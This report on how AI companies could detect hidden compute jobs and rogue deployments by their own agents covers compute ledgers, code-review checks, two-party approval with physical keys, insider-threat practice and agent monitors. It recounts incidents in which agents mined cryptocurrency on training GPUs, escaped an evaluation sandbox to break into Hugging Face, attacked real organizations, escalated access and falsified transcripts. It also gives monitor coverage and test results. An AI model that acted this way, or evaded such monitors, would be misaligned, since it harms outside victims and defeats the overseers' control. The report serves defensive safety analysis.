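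METR concluded that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. METR did not use "motive" to mean a long-term plan to gain power, and it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps toward such a plan outside artificial scenarios.

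METR also concluded that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale if the company actively investigated, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were good at engineering work whose results are easy to check, but much worse at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an opponent would do.

These findings are reassuring only if something prompts an active investigation, and METR's conclusion does not cover how long a deployment might run before anyone becomes suspicious. Compute accounting could provide that prompt. The inability to hide from an investigation would be a substantial protection if compute use that the records couldn't explain led to one within a day, but a weaker protection if the company had to wait for an employee to notice something odd.

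A large rogue deployment with its own accelerators would leave a large gap in the ledger, but a small one might be mistaken for a faulty record or a forgotten experiment. METR expected agents to become capable of more robust rogue deployments within months, so its findings from early 2026 may not apply to the models companies use now.

The pilot also covered OpenAI, Google and Meta, which gave METR details of their internal use and monitoring that outsiders could not otherwise have examined. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the main findings describe these three companies and Anthropic together, and do not show which companies have better compute controls or whether any of them keeps a ledger that could reveal a hidden job.

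Public decisions about releasing a model are a poor substitute for this information. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. Such a delay protects the public from misuse of the model, but the company's employees and agents may still be using it.

METR presents the pilot as a template for regular assessments of whole companies, which it considers more promising than examining a single model when it is released publicly. Company-wide assessments suit the problem of unauthorized compute use because a company can start using a model internally long before releasing it, and whether an agent can run a hidden job depends as much on the company's clusters and permissions as on the model.

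### Who reviews the reports

Anthropic's policy also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints part of the company's board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes. Mowshowitz noted in August that the trust had not requested a review of the new report.

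Anthropic describes specific weaknesses of its monitoring only in the unredacted report. According to the security blog, the company wants to keep them out of search results and training data. That is a good reason to withhold them, but outside review matters here because the public can't judge how easily an agent could avoid the monitors.

Anthropic's case for low risk also depends heavily on its claim that current models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. Mowshowitz points out that the company acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

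To the extent that the risk is low because models have limited abilities, that protection will weaken as models improve. A compute ledger does not depend on a model's good intentions, so it could still help then if the model could not alter the records.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Anthropic publishes its ratings under its own policy. In February, the company wrote that the report might meet some regulatory requirements but was not designed to meet them all. Anthropic addresses the specific definitions in California's SB 53 in separate documents.

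SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. It does not prescribe a compute ledger, attestation or any other particular control. Developers assess themselves, although they must describe how they use outside assessors.

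The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in both respects. The version published in July 2025 calls for the protections against insider threats mentioned earlier and, with some exceptions, for independent outside evaluations of the most capable models. However, an evaluator could test a model thoroughly without auditing the company's cluster or seeing its scheduler logs.

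In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their systems tested before release by people inside and outside the company, and to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards that protect unreleased model weights. A company could still use a model internally for months before testing it, and the commitments did not include outside audits of how companies use their own models.

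## Incidents in which agents took compute or reached outside systems

Several organizations have described incidents involving their own agents. In the clearest public case of unauthorized compute use, an agent mined cryptocurrency on chips that its developer had set aside for training. The better-known cases of 2026 involve agents that attacked other organizations' systems during security tests. People had approved those tests and knew the agents were running, so these were not hidden jobs or rogue deployments. They are still evidence of how long an organization can take to notice what its agents are doing.

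### Mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an open-source agent model. During reinforcement learning, ROME attempted tasks by running code and using tools inside sandboxes.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from servers being used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The training team first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected a badly configured outbound filter or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running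 code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the steps that caused the traffic.

The agent diverted GPU capacity from training to mine cryptocurrency, though no prompt asked for mining and no task required it. In one instance, it also opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. The researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but they do not say how mining could have helped the agent earn a reward, how long it lasted, or how much compute it used.

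They describe changes only to the model's training. They sorted the unsafe behavior in their logs into categories, built tasks that tempt an agent to overstep its permissions, and trained the model on examples of safe conduct in such tasks. They mention no new quota, compute audit or firewall rule.

The firewall detected the mining because miners normally have to communicate with outside computers. An extra training run or a private copy of a model could run entirely inside the company, so a firewall that monitors outbound traffic might not detect either one. The firewall also could not identify the agent as the cause, so the team needed detailed logs of what the agent had done and when.

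Attestation would probably not have detected the mining, because the servers could have loaded the software they were supposed to load. A rule that accelerators run only signed code might have blocked the mining program, but the draft SL5 standard does not apply that rule to ordinary research experiments.

A compute ledger might also have shown no discrepancy, since the GPUs belonged to an approved training job. The company would have had to compare the chips' activity with the progress of the training run to find the missing capacity. That comparison is difficult in this kind of training because, according to *Let It Flow*, many GPUs are underused while the slowest episodes finish, so useful work per GPU-hour varies even when nothing is wrong.

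Telemetry classifiers would have had a better chance of detecting the mining, because mining is suspicious whoever starts it, but it may be harder to recognize when it shares chips with a training run. A list of the network addresses each agent is allowed to contact, as in AEGIS, could have triggered an alert and pointed to the agent responsible.

### Jobs deleted by mistake

Agents can also waste compute by destroying other work. Anthropic has reported two cases in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted cluster jobs in bulk. Like the unmonitored sub-agent described earlier, it did the damage inside an environment it had permission to use.

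Such an accident could easily waste more compute than a small hidden job uses. If an agent deletes 50 jobs, each of which has run on 64 accelerators for ten hours since it last saved its progress, the company loses 32,000 accelerator-hours of work, 20 times the unexplained entry in the sample ledger above.

Attestation and workload classification do little to prevent these deletions, because the machines and the deleted jobs may all be legitimate. Ordinary permissions are more useful. An agent that works under an employee's account can usually delete whatever the employee can, but if the agent has its own account, the scheduler can let it delete only the jobs it started. The scheduler could also require a person to confirm any deletion above a certain size, which would be much cheaper than new hardware.

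### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The largest of the 2026 cases affected both OpenAI's own machines and an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model did most of this.

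The agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

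OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. OpenAI lists them in its technical report:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The message board's existence was still not apparent to the leaders of the July 5 response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research environment | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
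| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had crashed a shared software service | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving the service's credentials | Staff stopped the test and began a wider investigation |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that the company found the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere,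 and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Before July 19, people saw parts of the activity but did not recognize how serious it was or tell those who needed to know. This, rather than a lack of alerts, was therefore OpenAI's main problem. A compute ledger would have the same weakness if its alerts went to staff who assumed strange behavior was a normal part of testing.

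On July 19, agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster that supported its virtual machines. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and terminated six pods (groups of programs that a cluster runs as a unit), all created by the models. The pods are the closest thing in the case to hidden jobs because nobody had approved them, but OpenAI does not report that they trained or ran a model. Comparing running pods with recorded approvals could have exposed them, if the comparison ran on a system the agents did not control. A ledger that counted only accelerator-hours might have missed them, because a cluster for virtual machines may run mostly on ordinary processors.

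Agents with this much access can also threaten security monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. This is a reason to keep logs and their credentials on separately administered systems.

Most of the compute came from approved tests. OpenAI says the message board allowed agents to pool work and computing power from separate evaluations. Every hour of that compute could have matched an approved job in a ledger while the agents were using it to attack another company.

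Compute records would have been more useful during the shutdown. OpenAI reported internally by July 23 that it had stopped all workloads using the research model's family and locked down the weights. On July 29, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version) from the same family that had been receiving little traffic. Nothing suggests that an agent had hidden it. But METR had earlier concluded that agents could not keep a rogue deployment running against a determined company, and that conclusion depends on the company being able to find every copy. An inventory of which models are running on which machines would make finding them faster and more reliable.

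OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and networks. It also now requires automated monitoring of the models' reasoning in tests and training like these. It had not monitored the evaluations in the incident this way. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule could have stopped the run on June 27 if OpenAI had rated the alert severe enough. The rule is practical only for monitors with few false alarms.

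### Four incidents found in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

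In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. In the most serious of the three cases, a model in four runs attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

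The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three victims had detected nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including the one with this incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

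Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that they had acted recklessly. The Alibaba team had also misread its incident at first. A company that finds an unexplained job should therefore keep the evidence even if an innocent explanation seems likely.

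The error was in the network boundary, and the machines were not running unapproved software, so hardware attestation would not have helped. Automatic separation tests, like those Anthropic can run on its own network, could have found the open connection on Irregular's machines before any model did. Anthropic lists checks of internet access and closer review of network logs among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. The models were tested on dedicated machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems, so these cases provide little evidence about whether an agent could take compute from a research cluster.

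Anthropic has since strengthened its monitoring and set security requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. It has also added tests for the behavior it found.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the scope of the test. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

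In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. It ended after AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This response was much faster than those in the other cases, but the monitoring had detected only the Tor traffic, so the alert might have come later if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

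No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had approved the runs and the internet connection, but had not told the agents to avoid real people. It is now adding narrower network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior.

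### Counting what nobody noticed

These cases are too few and too different to give a rate of unauthorized behavior. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs were involved in an incident, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, ten of 122 were, or about one in 12. The models, tasks and instructions differed, and both organizations had asked agents to carry out cyberattacks in a test, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often a research agent would start an unapproved job.

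The organizations also chose what to disclose. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, but it set the dates they could examine, could redact nonpublic information, and excluded the attack on its own infrastructure. METR writes that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

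Even a complete set of transcripts can be inaccurate, because agents can falsify them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. Records from outside an agent's environment, such as network logs or power readings, would provide an independent check on when and where the agent was active.

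The known incidents were discovered because agents sent unusual traffic, disrupted a service, or left evidence in transcripts that somebody later searched. A small job that stays on internal machines and disrupts nothing is less likely to be discovered. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an unapproved job that never left the company's network. To look for such jobs, a company would have to compare its old scheduler logs with the activity its chips recorded, which is possible only if it has kept both.

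## Evidence from insider-threat practice

Companies dealt with employees who misused legitimate access long before they had AI agents. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as someone who abuses an organization's trust in ways that could do harm, and argues that the definition applies equally well to an AI system. An agent that uses an employee's credentials to start a hidden job would fit this definition.

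The evidence on human insiders is extensive but not very rigorous. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) drew on more than 3,000 incidents that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had collected since 2001. Each incident led to a conviction or a finding of liability, so the collection leaves out insiders who were never caught or taken to court. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that the empirical evidence for many established practices is limited. The case for these practices therefore comes from repeated experience of what goes wrong, and nobody knows how often the practices succeed.

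### Employees who mined cryptocurrency

The closest human precedent for a hidden compute job is an employee who mines cryptocurrency on an employer's computers. In a similar case, a Minnesota man repeatedly got into his former employer's cloud account between December 2020 and May 2021 and used it to mine Ethereum. According to the US Justice Department, the mining cost the company over $45,000 and earned him just over $7,000. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud.

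The company paid about six dollars for every dollar he made. People and agents have little reason to use compute efficiently when they don't pay for it. The man could also still get into the account after he had left. The 22 best practices from Gardner and colleagues include a thorough procedure for departing employees, and a company needs a similar one for agents whose projects have ended.

CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers* reports a similar case, in which a contractor mined about $7,000 worth of cryptocurrency on supercomputers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

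Miners have to collect their money. The Minnesota man left a financial trail when he moved his through a digital wallet and a cryptocurrency exchange to his bank. An agent that starts an extra training run to finish its task leaves no such trail, so investigators would rely more on compute records.

An agent could also work much faster. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, $45,000 buys 15,000 accelerator-hours. The Minnesota man's mining went on for about five months, but an agent that obtained 1,000 accelerators would use that many accelerator-hours in 15 hours. A month-end audit might limit the damage from a human miner but would come too late to limit the damage from the agent.

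Agents differ from human insiders in more than speed. A company can run hundreds of copies of an agent, each with the permissions of the employee it works for, and the copies can't be imprisoned. But the company can also record everything an agent writes, test the agent thousands of times and switch it off. These differences make some of the usual insider-threat practices less effective against agents and others more effective.

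### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each user only the access their work requires. It limits the harm a dishonest or careless insider can do. Access tends to accumulate because employees who change roles often keep their old permissions. Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing permissions whenever somebody changes roles, and at least once a year.

An agent working under an employee's account immediately has all of this accumulated access. The employee may have forgotten that she can still submit jobs to a cluster she used two years ago, but an agent looking for available accelerators could discover that access within minutes.

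NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, applies least privilege to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which in principle already covers agents. A company can also be much stricter with agents than with people, because agents have no careers to disrupt. It could create a new account for each task, limit the account to one project and one cluster, and close it when the task ends, which few employees would put up with.

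These limits have to be technical, since Gardner and colleagues warn that employees can easily get around a separation that exists only as a policy. Anthropic has observed Claude Mythos Preview escalating its access within its execution environment when blocked, which the company lists as concerning behavior. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system could also persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming that it couldn't do its job otherwise. Because the manager wants the job done, someone else should decide whether to grant such requests.

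### Separation of duties and two-party approval

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process among several people, so that no one person can both commit and conceal a theft. Gardner and colleagues describe an executive director who wrote checks to himself. He could also edit the accounting system and the bank statements, and he made them match. A court ordered him to repay $400,000.

The equivalent for compute would be an employee who can launch jobs and also edit the records of who launched them. NIST advises against having the same people administer access controls and audit functions. If a company has separate teams for permissions and logs, but both hand their work to agents running the same model, the separation is weaker than it appears on the organization chart.

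Two-party approval applies the same principle to a single action. A bank, for example, may require two officials to sign a large cashier's check. The second official can catch mistakes. Gardner and colleagues explain that the rule also discourages malicious acts, because an employee would have to involve a colleague who might refuse or report them.

The rule fails if the colleague agrees to help. In another of their cases, a clerk at a department of motor vehicles and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driver's licenses over five years. Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's advice to consider rotating the people who give approvals. Rotation makes such arrangements harder to keep up.

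Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights, which prevents an agent that has taken over one employee's account from granting itself access. For operations on protected weights, the draft SL5 standard requires at least one of the two people to hold the highest level of internal clearance. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest enforcing two-person approval with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person holds enough of it to act alone.

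A rule about weights doesn't cover a hidden job that trains a small model from scratch, so the company would also need the launch approvals described earlier for large jobs.

### When the requester and the approver use the same model

Two-party approval works best when the two parties make different mistakes. The chance that an unauthorized job starts is

P(job starts) = P(agent requests it) × P(approver accepts it, given that the agent requested it)

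If another copy of the same model reviews an agent's request, whatever convinced the first copy that the job was acceptable would probably convince the second. In a hypothetical example, a careful employee might mistakenly accept five of 100 unauthorized requests, while the second copy might accept 90. When Anthropic investigated its models' attacks on real organizations, it found that their reasoning was biased toward believing that the targets were simulated. A reviewer running the same model could easily have shared that bias.

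Copies of a model may also be easier to recruit than human colleagues. A dishonest employee takes a risk by approaching a potential accomplice, but in the Hugging Face incident about 700 agents took part in the same attack. Rotating approvers does not help if they all run the same model.

The problem can remain even when the approver is human. An engineer who has to decide on 60 requests a day might ask an AI assistant to summarize each one and recommend a decision. The log would record each approval as human, but if the assistant runs the same model as the agents that made the requests, that model has supplied most of the judgment behind both the requests and the approvals. Companies already use AI in related checks, such as the AI-assisted reviews of proposed code changes that Anthropic includes among its measures for blocking harmful actions.

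Martin and Mercer recommend using models from different vendors to check each other's outputs, much as human colleagues may notice when one of them behaves oddly. These models should share fewer mistakes than models from one vendor, although those trained on similar data may still share some.

The company can also change what the approver sees. An agent's own description of a job is the least reliable part of a request, so the scheduler can instead show the number of accelerators, the time limit, the project's owner and whether anybody has reviewed the program. An engineer can check those facts quickly without asking a model to interpret them.

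### A key that an agent cannot press

An agent that controls an employee's computer may be able to click an "approve" button just as the employee would. It can't touch a physical security key, the small device that employees at companies such as Anthropic already use to sign in. A company could use the same kind of device to approve large jobs:

1. The scheduler takes a fingerprint of the request, including the program, its settings, the number of accelerators and the time limit.
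2. The approver reads the request on a device that no agent can control.
3. The approver touches the key, which signs the fingerprint.
4. The scheduler checks the signature and starts only a job that matches the fingerprint.

If anyone changes the program or doubles the number of accelerators, the fingerprint changes and the job needs a new approval. The signature is good evidence that a person was present and that the job stayed the same afterward. The approver needs the separate device because a typical security key has no screen to show what it is about to sign.

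The touch doesn't prove that the person read the request. Like other approvals, a touch means more when requests are rare, so the company should require one only for serious actions, such as releasing a model's weights, giving an agent new permissions or starting a very large job. For the weights, the key service described earlier could require signatures from two people as well as a valid attestation from the machine. To get the weights, an agent would then need help from two people or a flaw in the system that checks the signatures.

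### Google's check for reviewed code

An approver can make a better decision about a job if somebody has already reviewed its code. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the company enforces code review on Borg, its cluster scheduler. The check is meant to stop an employee acting alone, or an intruder with an employee's password, from running unreviewed software that can reach sensitive data.

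By default, software goes through four stages before it runs:

1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews and approves the code.
2. An isolated system builds the program from that code and signs a certificate that lists the sources it used.
3. Someone submits the program to Borg as a job, along with its settings, which have gone through the same review.
4. Borg checks the job against the rules for the service it belongs to. If the job passes, Borg starts it and gives it the cryptographic credentials it needs to reach other services.

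Borg makes this check even if the person submitting the job has permission to do so, so an agent with an employee's valid credentials would still be unable to start an unreviewed program under a protected service's identity. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*, which introduced a similar product for customers, mentions cryptocurrency-mining software as an example of malicious code that an insider might otherwise secretly add to a program.

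At least once a day, Google also checks whether running jobs still comply with their rules, and notifies the service's owners if one does not. Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but they have to give a reason. The system then saves a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. It would be sensible to require a physical key for an override like this.

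Google runs hundreds of thousands of jobs this way, which shows that a large company can enforce code review without halting its services. Google gives no figures for how many harmful jobs the check has stopped.

The exceptions matter most for hidden jobs. Google allows development and testing jobs to run with fewer controls if they can't reach sensitive data. It also makes an exception for iterative development of machine-learning code, where it says human review before each run doesn't work well and uses other controls that it does not describe. Agents at an AI company spend much of their time on this kind of work. The SL5 draft similarly allows experiments to run unreviewed code outside the weight enclaves.

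For services that run the same software every day, however, the check could stop most attempts to replace an approved program with something else. It would work less well against unnecessary extra copies of an approved program, and it depends on the quality of the reviews. Agents can write code faster than people can read it, and if a company responds by letting the model that wrote the code also review it, the second signature adds much less protection.

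### Vetting and the SL5 personnel tiers

Vetting tries to identify untrustworthy people before they receive access. The SL5 draft assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels, called SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Employees at every level fill out a detailed background form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The requirements become stricter with each level:

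| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; at SenL-1, new screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More intensive monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Acknowledging two-party approval; giving notice of travel |
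| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians of model weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to keep out spies working for a capable state, and they raise the possibility of government help. In *Security*, a talk given the year before, Thiergart (2025) called US government clearances too slow for AI companies. She also warned that compartmentalizing information as strictly as government insider programs do would reduce productivity too much.

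Most of these checks make no sense for an agent, which has no criminal record, foreign relatives or debts. Checking people still helps indirectly, because an agent without a body may need a human accomplice to get past physical controls. Martin and Mercer also look for equivalent checks on the agent itself. They compare a model's published documentation to a résumé, and suggest that an organization such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems.

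A company can test an AI agent much more extensively than a job applicant. It can put a model through 10,000 staged temptations and repeat the tests after every change. The results also apply to every copy of the same version under similar conditions. But the copies share the same flaws too. A company with 1,000 employees might have one who would misuse its machines, whereas 1,000 agents running the same model might all do so in the same situation.

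Initial vetting isn't enough for human or AI insiders. Most known human insiders turned against their organizations after joining, according to Martin and Mercer. An agent's behavior can change when its developers update the model or edit its instructions, and Martin and Mercer warn that updates may receive less scrutiny than the original system. A company should therefore repeat its tests with each update, which could be far more often than every 13 months.

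Good test results can still mislead. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could, in principle, decide that getting caught is too risky and then do nothing noticeably wrong for many months. It considers this very unlikely in Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, which it thinks would have shown warning signs first.

### Deterrence and responsibility

Employers warn staff about monitoring partly so that anyone considering misuse will think they are likely to be caught. In the mining cases, the consequences included a criminal conviction. An agent doesn't face that punishment, and if it responds to the risk of detection at all, it might hide its actions rather than stop.

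Martin and Mercer see a role for deterrence against people who might manipulate a company's AI systems, since those people can still be taken to court. They add that nobody has settled who should be accountable when an AI system causes harm. A company can settle part of this internally by naming an employee as the owner of each agent and its jobs. The owner then has a reason to limit what the agent may do and to answer questions about unexplained compute use. But nobody can follow hundreds of fast-moving agents, so the company should also limit how many agents one person may supervise.

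### Logs, investigations and the off switch

Logging is meant to reveal misuse that the other practices failed to prevent, but somebody has to interpret the logs correctly. Gardner and colleagues describe a financial analyst who came to the office every Sunday and downloaded 20,000 mortgage applicants' records each time, taking more than two million over two years. His employer noticed the visits and assumed that he was hardworking. The employer had also blocked portable storage on nearly all of its computers, but he found one that it had missed.

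A second company investigated unusual behavior, whereas the first organization had accepted a flattering explanation for it. A system administrator noticed suspicious network traffic after hours and traced it to the workstation of a temporary customer-service worker. A manager investigated and found that she had been copying company files and had posted at least one customer's credit card details online. She ignored a warning, and the company later fired her.

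Many of the usual warning signs don't work for agents. Working at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is normal for them. NIST considers personnel records useful because some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntlement or conflict with colleagues, but an agent won't have such a record and may remain polite throughout.

A company can record far more about an agent than about a person, including each instruction it receives, each command it runs and any reasoning it writes down. Employee monitoring raises legal and privacy concerns that mostly don't apply to an agent, although its logs may contain employees' messages. Investigators can also rerun an agent from the same point with different evidence, which they can't do with a human suspect. Anthropic did this when it reconsidered its incidents.

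However, monitoring methods that work on an office network may not keep up with the volume of traffic inside a training cluster. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, were not designed for AI training. The foundation recommends adapting existing standards to AI data centers and preparing response plans for incidents such as the theft of model weights.

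Investigators who suspect an employee can suspend the employee's access while they look into it. A company can go further with an agent and stop it completely, without a disciplinary hearing or a risk of retaliation. Stopping one agent disrupts little work, but if the fault lies in the model, the company may have to stop every copy, including those doing useful work. The foundation warns that the cost of lost compute time complicates such decisions. A company can act more quickly if it has decided in advance who may order a shutdown and which jobs can safely be interrupted.

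## Evidence on monitoring the agents themselves

An AI agent often produces a written record of its thinking as it works, which investigators rarely have for a human insider. Software-level AI control uses this record and limits what the agent can do, without assuming that the agent is trustworthy. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

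Agent monitoring can draw on the task a person gave the agent, the commands the agent ran and the reasons it wrote down, none of which appear in hardware records. In the sample ledger above, 1,600 accelerator-hours in the scheduler's log had no matching approval, and the manager could explain them only by reading the agent's instructions. An automated monitor with access to the same instructions might have flagged the job when the agent submitted it.

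### Reading logs and blocking actions

A company can check an agent's actions afterward or hold each action until it has been checked. To check afterward, it logs the agent's instructions, reasoning and commands. Another model usually reads the log and passes suspicious cases to a person. The check can be slow and thorough because the agent doesn't have to wait for it, but by then the action has already happened.

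Blocking controls check an action before it happens. A sandbox applies fixed limits, while a classifier evaluates each command. If the classifier flags a command, the agent has to get a person's approval or find another way to do the task. Every false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so the company has a reason to make a blocking classifier less sensitive than a monitor that reviews actions afterward.

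The choice depends partly on whether the company can undo the harm. If it finds a hidden job after an hour, it can cancel the job and lose only an hour of compute, but it can't recall weights that have reached an outside server. Anthropic describes its after-the-fact monitoring as a significant defense against threats it can recover from, and its August report makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible harm.

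The public evidence for blocking is weaker. In April, Anthropic was using either a sandbox or a blocking classifier for its most autonomous internal agents. It had not tested either against self-exfiltration or rogue deployment, and it thought Claude Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them. It still expected them to make such attempts slightly less likely to succeed and harder to hide.

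People and a Claude model also review code changes before they enter Anthropic's shared codebases. The model looks for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects. This automated review mainly covers infrastructure code, because researchers add their experiments to the main codebase less consistently.

The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its agents acted against real people in July. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring by October 1, when it was able to resume most testing.

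### Anthropic's coverage and test results

In February 2026, Anthropic listed automatic after-the-fact monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, among its safeguards. The April report describes a broader system with two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. The first reads what agents write, including their reasoning. It covers most internal users and checks all of this output from the most common agent programs. The second also reads the prompts, so it can compare an agent's actions with its task. It checks a quarter of the actions from those programs, samples of other traffic, and everything the first monitor flags.

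A one-quarter sample covers more than it might seem to, because most agent sessions contain many actions. If the company picked actions independently, the chance of checking at least one action in a ten-action session would be

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Together, the monitors covered most of Anthropic's agent use in April, but only a minority of the use inside sandboxes. The company has separate monitors for reinforcement learning and keeps logs of most test runs for later investigation.

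Anthropic tested the monitor that reads prompts in two versions. The earlier version gave its verdict immediately, and the later one reasoned in writing first. The April report gives these results:

| Test | Flagged by the earlier version | Flagged by the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent secretly attempts a side task, with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Agent secretly attempts a side task, without extended reasoning | 89% | 94% |
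| Mythos Preview succeeds at a side task in a second benchmark (69 cases) | 70% | 93% |
| Artificial records of dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
| Real internal records of reckless behavior or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary monitored traffic (lower is better) | 0.3% | 1% |

The real internal records most closely resemble everyday overreach, but they cover only seven cases, too few to show which version is better. None of the tests measured how often the monitors would notice a hidden job. Testers found weaknesses, including one attack strategy that the monitors almost never caught.

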